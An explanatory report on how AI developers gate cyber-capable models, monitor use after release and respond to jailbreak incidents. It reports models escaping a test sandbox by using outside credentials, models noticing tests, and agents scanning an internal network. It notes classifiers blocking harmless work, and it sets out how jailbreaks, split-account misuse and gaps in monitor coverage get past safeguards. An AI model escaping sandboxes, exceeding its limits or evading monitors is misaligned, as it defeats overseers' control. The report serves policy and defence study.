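On 26 June OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI restricted the release at the administration's request, shortly after an executive order set up a voluntary process for vetting new models. The company did not name the customers, and it objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one without any law or oversight. Her objection applies less to access programmes that developers run themselves, since a company may choose its customers. However, applicants to those programmes also have no independent body to appeal to.

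OpenAI's own programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and accepts individuals. Daybreak Red covers exploit development and similar work, and accepts only organisations. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public got a version with strong safeguards against hacking, while a small group of "alpha testers" got the full abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can also apply stricter refusals to users OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

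OpenAI had said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but by the end of November this had happened only in part. According to OpenAI's Daybreak help page, an organisation with only Blue approval still got Astra with the same safeguards as the public. Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Red customers.

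Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes its members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. They may use the models for defence and academic research. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires each person to log in individually and each organisation to track what its employees do. Only internal security teams may have access. Gemini 4 Argon went to Fairwind members first. Xataka reported in early October that Google planned to offer it to paying customers once it had passed more safety tests.

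### Conditions for wider release

A developer can widen access by approving more people for the less restricted version or by releasing a more restricted version to everyone. Anthropic has done both, and in November it added a compromise. Any business on its Enterprise plan can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

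| Model | First restricted release | First users | Stated condition for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, about 200 from June | For a public model of similar ability, safeguards that reliably prevent misuse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | About 20 customers | A testing period; OpenAI expected wider release within weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber abilities | September 2026 | A small group of testers | OpenAI's confidence that the model has "the right calibration" |
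| Gemini 4 Argon | About the start of October 2026 | Selected security workers | More safety tests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | None beyond approval for Red; OpenAI expected to reach all Red customers within weeks |

None of these conditions includes a figure that an outsider could check. In the case of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not yet developed the strong and precise safeguards that a public release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were robust enough. Both statements may have been true, since Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months and the last tests could have finished that week. But Anthropic had not published a standard for "robust enough", so nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had become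 more willing to accept the risk.

A usable standard might specify how many hours skilled attackers must fail to find a universal jailbreak, and what share of known attacks the safeguards must stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale that could form part of such a standard. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily other people could learn the technique. Anthropic designed the scale to decide how to respond after release, but a company could also use it before release by committing to wait while any jailbreak above a certain score still works.

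### Approved organisations and their staff

A developer that approves a company relies on the company to choose and supervise the people who use the model. For Red Team Access, an applicant attests that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic does not run the background checks itself, and the organisation's administrators can add team members without a new application. Anthropic can enforce some other requirements directly. For example, it can block long-lived API keys, the codes that let software use the model, because an outsider could use a stolen key to gain access. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, whatever their job.

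Caps on users limit exposure. Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners to Specialized Access, its highest tier, which allows each organisation 25 users. With about 200 organisations, up to 5,000 people could have access. This was generous, since Anthropic advises that most infrastructure organisations doing defensive work don't need that tier.

Contractors can be another route to a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum was using Mythos Preview without permission, citing one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", in a statement carried by Arab News'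 *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The statement does not establish that anyone gained access, but it does show that a supplier's systems were a plausible route to a model that Anthropic had offered to only about 50 organisations. Vetting those organisations would not have closed that route.

Checking users also does not change the model's own behaviour. Anthropic tested several models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. OpenAI reported a similar improvement in tests without its usual safety instructions, where GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI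 Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

The newer figures are much better, but customers had already received the earlier models, which they use on the software they most need to protect. Anthropic's test practically encouraged escape, so its percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also identified its situation as a possible test more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI advises its Daybreak customers to run security tasks in isolation, away from production systems and the open internet. A customer who ignores this advice takes on a risk that an identity check would not reveal.

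### What a restricted release teaches

OpenAI planned to watch how its first testers used Astra before admitting more people. Developers can use this kind of observation to find faults in the model and see whether it helps defenders. They learn much less about misuse, because they have chosen testers who are unlikely to attempt it.

A lack of abuse among approved users is weak evidence that abuse would be rare among the public, even if the group is large. If 5,000 approved users were a random sample of the public and none of them abused the model, the true rate of abuse could still be as high as six in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Among ten million public users, that would mean 6,000 abusers. Approved users are far from a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

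The Glasswing partners also did not test the safeguards that Fable would need, which Anthropic was still developing. Anthropic saw this problem in April and planned to introduce new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 carried cybersecurity safeguards before Fable's release. This was a sensible way to gain experience with public use, but criminals have less reason to attack the safeguards on a weaker model. Fable's safeguards also covered more subjects than the Opus ones and blocked many more harmless requests as a safety margin.

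Within three days of public release, the US government imposed the export controls that took both models offline, in response to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

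By November Anthropic had reduced such interruptions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company considers its safeguards just as robust. The reduction is easier to believe than the claim about robustness. Developers quickly learn where a model blocks too much because customers complain when it refuses ordinary work, but criminals who get past the safeguards have a strong incentive to hide it.

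### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Xataka argues that nobody can audit a model that a company keeps closed, and notes that Google itself published Argon's test results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an earlier restricted Google model, raised the same problem. It found 55 confirmed issues in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* points out that Google had published neither the model's false-alarm rate nor any independent test in real use.

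Outsiders can check some claims about the flaws a model finds. Maintainers who fix a flaw in their software can confirm that it was real. Google, for example, fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found and gave the flaw a public identifier. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later let it prove it already knew the details. The UK institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

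These checks mostly concern what the models can do. A repaired browser is good evidence that a model finds flaws, but it doesn't show how many approved users broke the rules or whether the developer noticed. Developers could publish how many applications they rejected, accounts they suspended and alerts they investigated without naming customers or helping attackers.

### Whether the benefits justify the costs

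The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. By that month, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many other organisations depend on the partners' software, so one repair can protect millions of people who never use the model.

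Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers would use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Slow repairs make early access more valuable, but only if the organisations that get it have enough staff to use it.

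The head start also reaches few organisations directly. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could use the tool to improve them while their competitors had to wait. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest too.

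The developers have partly answered this criticism. OpenAI says a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and it is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for poorer government agencies and essential services. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its verification programme now lets any security team apply, and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. These measures reduce the early partners' advantage but do not remove it, because a rival given access in October has still lost six months.

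Some researchers object that Daybreak Blue's restrictions leave defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were getting frequent refusals. OpenAI's figure of 2.0% for Blue users supports the objection, though it covers only the most dangerous kinds of request, and Blue is meant for other work. The objection is strongest when open-weight models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones. If they are much less capable, withholding the better model still denies attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

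Access restrictions limit independent research most at the upper tiers. A researcher working alone can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but not for the tiers that allow exploit development, where the risks most need study. Fable's general release helped in one way, because anyone can now test the public safeguards. Anthropic has also opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks.

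## Monitoring after release

After general release, a developer knows little about most of its users and has to judge them mainly by what they ask the model to do. It does this through layers of checks, some of which run before the user gets an answer, while others may take days.

### The path of a request

If a user asks Fable 5 for code to exploit a flaw in a bank's software, the model may decline, because Anthropic trained it to turn down dangerous requests. This training changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a user may still get an answer by rephrasing the request, breaking it into steps or putting it in a different context.

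Even if the model would comply with a harmful request, a classifier can block the exchange. Developers can instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. They can also train a dedicated model, which takes longer to build but can check an answer while the main model is still writing it. A probe of the main model's internal activity is the cheapest option, but it generally needs retraining for each new version of the model. A developer that ships an update before retraining its probes creates a version gap.

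Later, automated systems look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If, hypothetically, each of 300 variations had a 1% chance of working, at least one would probably succeed. A classifier that examines each request separately would block about 297 of them but would not detect that one account was repeatedly trying the same thing. A system that stores the requests can detect this repetition.

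Finally, a person may read the flagged conversations and decide what to do. The developer can end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. According to the forum's report, people are better than machines at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now. But they are slow, and they have to read what users wrote.

### Fable 5's safety margin

A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some harmful ones. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block cybersecurity requests that are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, along with ambiguous ones and some that are probably harmless. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because a defender might make it as easily as an attacker. Anthropic calls the blocked requests that are probably harmless the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for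 any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier correctly rates each of 1,000 requests as 2% likely to be harmful. If the developer blocks them all, it stops about 20 harmful requests and about 980 harmless ones. This could be justified if each of the 20 might help someone shut down a hospital's computers, but excessive if they would only help someone crash a friend's website.

Because of the margin, a programmer who is only debugging may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of the model they are paying for. Anthropic expected such interruptions to frustrate users and accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

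The margin also limits the harm from a minor jailbreak, because a request that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution does little harm if it gets through. Anthropic classed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found as a jailbreak of this kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

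However, Anthropic decides where the margin ends and real harm begins. In one case the Amazon researchers got code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which sounds like more than a harmless request caught by mistake. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. That is a good argument that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but it has little bearing on the classifier's failure to stop something Anthropic meant it to block. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises a related objection for corporate customers, that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of these guardrails itself, without real public governance.

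### Coverage and accuracy

A developer can improve monitoring by making it more accurate or by extending it to more of the model's use. A simple formula shows how the two compare. Suppose the model's refusals miss a share *a* of harmful requests. Monitoring sees a share *c* of the requests that remain and misses a share *b* of those it sees. The share of all harmful requests that gets through is then

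a × (c × b + 1 − c)

The term c × b stands for requests that monitoring examines and wrongly passes, and 1 − c for requests that it never examines. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Case | a | b | c | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.8% |
| More accurate monitoring | 10% | 1% | 80% | 2.08% |
| Complete coverage | 10% | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| Misusers move to unmonitored routes | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
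| Misusers move, and monitoring is more accurate | 10% | 1% | 50% | 5.05% |

Closing the gap in the monitor's coverage helps more than cutting its error rate by a factor of ten. At the starting point, 20% of the remaining requests get through because the monitor doesn't cover them, and only 8% because it misclassifies them. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would let 2% of the total through, because it would still cover only 80% of the remaining requests. If coverage were 95%, the developer would gain more from improving accuracy.

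*c* is the share of harmful requests that are monitored, which may be very different from the monitored share of all traffic. A developer could monitor 99% of all traffic and still have a *c* of 50% if half of the misuse went through the other 1%. Misusers have a strong incentive to look for that 1%, and they can learn much about where it is from the terms of service. Once they move there, a better monitor hardly helps, as the last two rows of the table show.

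The formula makes two simplifications, and correcting them would generally make the result worse. It treats the layers as independent, but wording that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. It also uses the same *a* for every route, although an unmonitored copy of a model may refuse less.

### What developers can see

In their current terms, Anthropic and OpenAI set out several routes to their models, and the companies see different amounts on each:

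| Route | What the developer can examine |
|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Conversations as they happen and afterwards |
| Business access on default terms | The same, with stored records typically kept for about 30 days |
| Business access with zero data retention | Each request as it happens, but no stored conversations |
| Another company's cloud | Each request as it happens; stored records may stay with the cloud company |
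| Fine-tuning on OpenAI's servers | The training job and its data |
| Open-weight copies on other people's machines | Nothing |

#### Customers with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI ordinarily keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved business customers can have their content excluded. Those customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. Whatever a customer's terms, OpenAI still keeps some content, including images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

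Anthropic requires data retention of at least 30 days for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only the Fable and Mythos models released since June. Eligible customers can still use older Claude models without retention. It makes sense to start with the models that could do the most damage, but best-of-N attacks work the same way on older models, and Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

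#### Traffic on other companies' clouds

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic applies its retention rule there too, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment, so Anthropic's investigators may not have ready access to the evidence. For OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, according to the forum's report, Microsoft employees review conversations when automated classifiers' confidence is too low.

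#### Fine-tuned copies

A customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken its refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs, so it can examine the data. The forum suggests that developers screen these datasets and compare the model's behaviour before and after training. The comparison seems more dependable, because screening can easily miss a few dozen harmful examples among 50,000 harmless ones.

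#### Misuse across accounts and developers

An attacker can divide a task among several accounts so that the requests from any one account don't reveal the task's purpose. The attacker might use one account to ask how a company's login system works, a second to ask for a program that tests passwords, and a third to ask how to compress and move large files. A developer that stores the requests may be able to connect the accounts through shared payment details, timing or wording.

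If the attacker sends one of those requests to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and another to Google, no company has the whole sequence. Developers share information about threats voluntarily. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant patterns of misuse and to supply its threat reports before publishing them. A government that received such notices from several companies could combine them, but only if each company had recognised its part of the sequence as suspicious.

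#### Open-weight copies

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer doesn't receive the requests, so it cannot block an answer, close an account or count how often people misuse the model. With no monitoring, *c* in the formula is zero. The user can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so *a* can approach 100%, and then almost every harmful request gets through.

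A company that builds a public service on an open-weight model can add its own monitoring to keep customers from misusing the service, for example with the classifiers published by Meta (Llama Guard) and Google (ShieldGemma), but a criminal who runs a private copy of the model can leave these tools out.

The developer's remaining option is to limit the model's capabilities before releasing the weights, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. According to the forum's report, this is probably not enough on its own, because much of the same knowledge is useful in medicine and computer security, and a user can supply the missing information in the prompt or by fine-tuning.

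### Privacy against detection

Businesses put medical records, unpublished financial results and privileged legal documents into these models. If a developer stores this material for 30 days, it could also leak from the developer's systems, and some customers are not allowed to let outsiders read it. Forrester pointed out in June that Anthropic's new rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated.

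Anthropic had expected the complaint, writing in its risk report that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*). To limit the intrusion, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read conversations, typically after an automated flag. It keeps data beyond the 30 days only if its systems have flagged it or the law requires it.

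#### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When automated checks find a possible risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. The customer can choose to share more to appeal or to help with an investigation.

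The scheme is for business customers. OpenAI's consumer plans never had zero data retention, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that their settings are unchanged.

By November OpenAI's terms also included two fallbacks. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer on a particular model and store the content in encrypted logs that people do not review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can also have staff read the content its classifiers flag. In both cases it notifies the customer in writing beforehand. Advance notice is fair to an honest company, but it also gives a dishonest one the chance to stop or move elsewhere.

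#### Anthropic's change of course

On 1 September, 12 weeks after introducing its retention rule, Anthropic announced a similar system. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags straight to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to review them.

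Anthropic announced the new system before it was ready, so it offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable in the meantime. In late November that offer was still open and included Fable 5.2. Yet in the announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company argued that it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data. By that reasoning, the temporary offer leaves a gap in coverage.

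The gap is limited because the offer mainly covers customers' internal business applications, real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer in response to misuse. But if a thief uses credentials stolen from an eligible bank, there are no stored records of that use either, and Anthropic cited credential theft as one of the dangers that justify retention.

#### Which threats the private designs can handle

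Before Anthropic changed course, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who holds the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case evidence and the developer to receive the alert. Anthropic's new system brings the two companies' approaches much closer.

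Giving the evidence to the customer works well against stolen credentials or a rogue employee, because the customer is a victim who wants the misuse to stop and knows who was supposed to be working at the time. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, such as a front company that passed the approval process. The company would receive detailed alerts about its own activity, which it could use to learn what triggers the monitor. The developer would have only a category, a severity rating and whatever explanation the company chose to give.

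An attacker who uses stolen accounts at two banks is also hard to catch, because each bank holds only its own records. The developer would have to compare signals from both banks to link the accounts, and a label such as "cyber, high" would also match many innocent customers.

How long a monitor keeps records also matters. If it keeps them for 30 days and an attacker sends one request a week for ten weeks, it never holds more than five of the ten requests at once. Keeping records longer would help, but it would also put more sensitive material at risk.

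Gogia considers such systems feasible but thinks it is difficult to verify that they work. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. After an update, a customer who has already checked the monitoring software must be able to tell whether the developer has changed what it reports. Neither company's announcement included a detection rate, so customers cannot compare the private systems with ordinary retention.

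Even so, customer-held records are probably the better choice for most large organisations. If customers dislike the alternative enough to obtain exemptions or switch to open-weight models, the developer's monitoring will be more accurate but cover fewer conversations. The case for letting the developer's staff read flagged conversations is much stronger for new or poorly understood customers, whose honesty is in question.

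### From an alert to a closed account

Most flags are false alarms, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service handles ten million conversations a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce about 10,090 flags, of which 90 would be real. At five minutes each, reviewing the day's flags would take about 840 hours.

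Developers rank alerts by severity and have people review only the most severe or least certain ones. The ranking depends on context that an alert's category label may leave out. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker can send the same request, and under Private Safety Processing OpenAI would see the same category for both. The tester's employer can quickly tell whether the request is legitimate by checking its list of authorised jobs. If the employer's security team ignores the alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff effectively did with the alarm of 27 June, the developer must either cut off a paying customer on weak evidence or wait.

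Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with other companies for jailbreaks, which can affect every account at once. It has promised to start on preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a case in the most severe class, and in June it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A full fix takes longer. Anthropic announced its new classifier for the Amazon bypass on 30 June, 18 days after the government acted on the report. Both models were off the market for nearly all of that time, so the wait exposed nobody. If the models had still been on sale, anyone who knew the technique could have kept using it until the classifier was ready.

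Delays are harder to judge for ordinary misuse. Developers publish threat reports about operations they have stopped, such as OpenAI's 2024 account of state-linked hackers. To show how quickly monitoring works, a report would have to give the dates of the first harmful request, the first alert and the closure of the account. These dates would help show whether a delay came from poor detection before the alert or from slow review or indecision after it. They would still cover only the cases the developer caught, which are likely to be the easiest for its monitors to detect.

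Closing an account is quick, but the user can register again under another name, buy stolen credentials or download an open-weight model. Identity checks make it harder to register again but don't prevent downloads.

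## Suspension, withdrawal and retirement

A developer can limit a released model in ways that range from closing one user's account to shutting the model down for everyone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe this range in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model is on sale, and borrowed much of their approach from how companies respond to cyberattacks.

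### The range of corrections

| Correction | Examples | Who loses something |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | The excluded users |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | Mostly heavy users |
| Limits on abilities | Filter answers, stop customers fine-tuning the model, prevent it from setting its own sub-goals | Anyone who needs the ability |
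| Limits on purpose | Forbid high-stakes uses, cut off web browsing and other tools | Customers in certain fields |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Everyone |

A developer can combine these measures. Outside auditors might keep the ability to fine-tune a model, for example, while everyone else loses it. The smaller corrections cause little enough disruption that a developer can use them on a suspicion. A developer that could only choose between full service and none would probably wait for strong evidence while the harm continued.

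The procedure has four stages. During preparation, the developer decides which dangers would call for a correction and who has the authority to order one. It also writes the right to restrict service into its contracts and agrees on fallbacks with customers who could not safely lose access to the model. During monitoring, it looks for problems using its own tools, repeated tests of the released model, users' reports and the press. During execution, staff first contain the damage, perhaps by closing an account, then repair the cause, which can take much longer. During recovery, the developer tests the repaired model, restores the service and finds out why earlier checks missed the problem.

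In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical. Journalists later discover that someone has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Following an existing plan, the security team brings back a limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and informs customers and government agencies. It lifts the limit several months later, after adding other protections. The original mistake was a version gap, since the company had made its model more capable without changing the weights.

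O'Brien and colleagues give examples of who could have the authority to act, but don't settle who should. At Toyota, any worker could stop the production line by pulling a cord. In a hypothetical case, the leader of a security team shuts a model down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such plan when they saw agents scanning the internal network on 27 June.

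### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic received the export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and it took effect immediately. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

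In the terms of the 2023 paper, the government ordered a limit on users, and Anthropic could comply only with a shutdown. The suspension was therefore broad both because of the danger the government saw and because Anthropic had no way to apply a narrower limit. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Anthropic's later verification programme would help only a little, because it covers a small share of users and many photo IDs do not prove citizenship.

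#### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The order came after the Amazon researchers reported getting past Fable's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, obtain exploit code. Officials feared that hostile actors could do the same and gain access to the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for approved partners. They had some reason to doubt the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks.

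Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

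The government may have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before issuing the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted such requests. CNAS likewise writes that the order followed Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately. If these accounts are correct, Anthropic knew of the concern for at least a short time before the letter arrived.

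By the end of June, Anthropic had examined the report with Amazon and the government and had test results to support its reply. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had matched what Fable did for the researchers. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, which is a reason to be cautious about what a developer says in the first hours of an incident.

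If these tests are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little, since they could do the same work with models that stayed on sale. Other companies and the government could repeat the tests with little effort, so the claim is easier to check than most. However, it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained and does not show how much further a more determined attacker could have got with a similar method. In late June, CNAS still considered the severity contested.

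#### The return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order is understandable because the government knew who the approved organisations were, and a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made no difference to partners whose version lacked them.

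The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

Fable returned with the classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post reports only CAISI's general praise for the safeguards.

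Judging by Anthropic's own account, the new classifier raised more false alarms with no clear benefit to users. It may have done more to reassure the government than to protect anyone. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the block would barely hinder an attacker unless Opus's own safeguards stopped the request.

### Why developers hesitate

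O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to be reluctant to withdraw a model. Withdrawal breaks customers' applications, which damages the company's reputation and sends customers to competitors. It may also breach contracts. Less careful companies may keep selling similar models, and open-weight models may soon have the same abilities, so withdrawing a model might improve safety very little. A company that foresees these problems may set its threshold for acting too high, or never build the tools it would need.

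Anthropic's reported refusal to pull Fable voluntarily fits this prediction. The company had confidentially filed to go public that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that the order could make investors doubt whether the company would stay at the forefront. But Anthropic also had a reasonable safety argument for refusing, since it thought the finding was trivial and warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. The commercial motive and the safety motive would each have led to the same decision, so the refusal is weak evidence for either.

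An order takes the decision out of the developer's hands, but this one did not solve the competitive problem because it applied to a single company, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, later compared the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of four leading models. Those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable's return, so they don't establish how strong Fable's safeguards were in early June. Still, removing one of the better-guarded models is a poor way to stop misuse if attackers can cheaply switch to a worse-guarded one.

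Developers have acted voluntarily when they had less to lose. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update within days, with the previous version available to replace it, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. Neither decision left paying customers without a flagship model they already used. Both decisions are to OpenAI's credit, but they hardly test the prediction, which is about withdrawals that hurt the developer.

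One remedy in the 2023 paper is for AI companies to form a mutual insurance club, like the ones shipowners use to pool large losses. The club would compensate a member that has to withdraw a model, but it would need rules to stop careless members from relying on the others' money.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed four criteria on 30 June and within days published a draft scale developed with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

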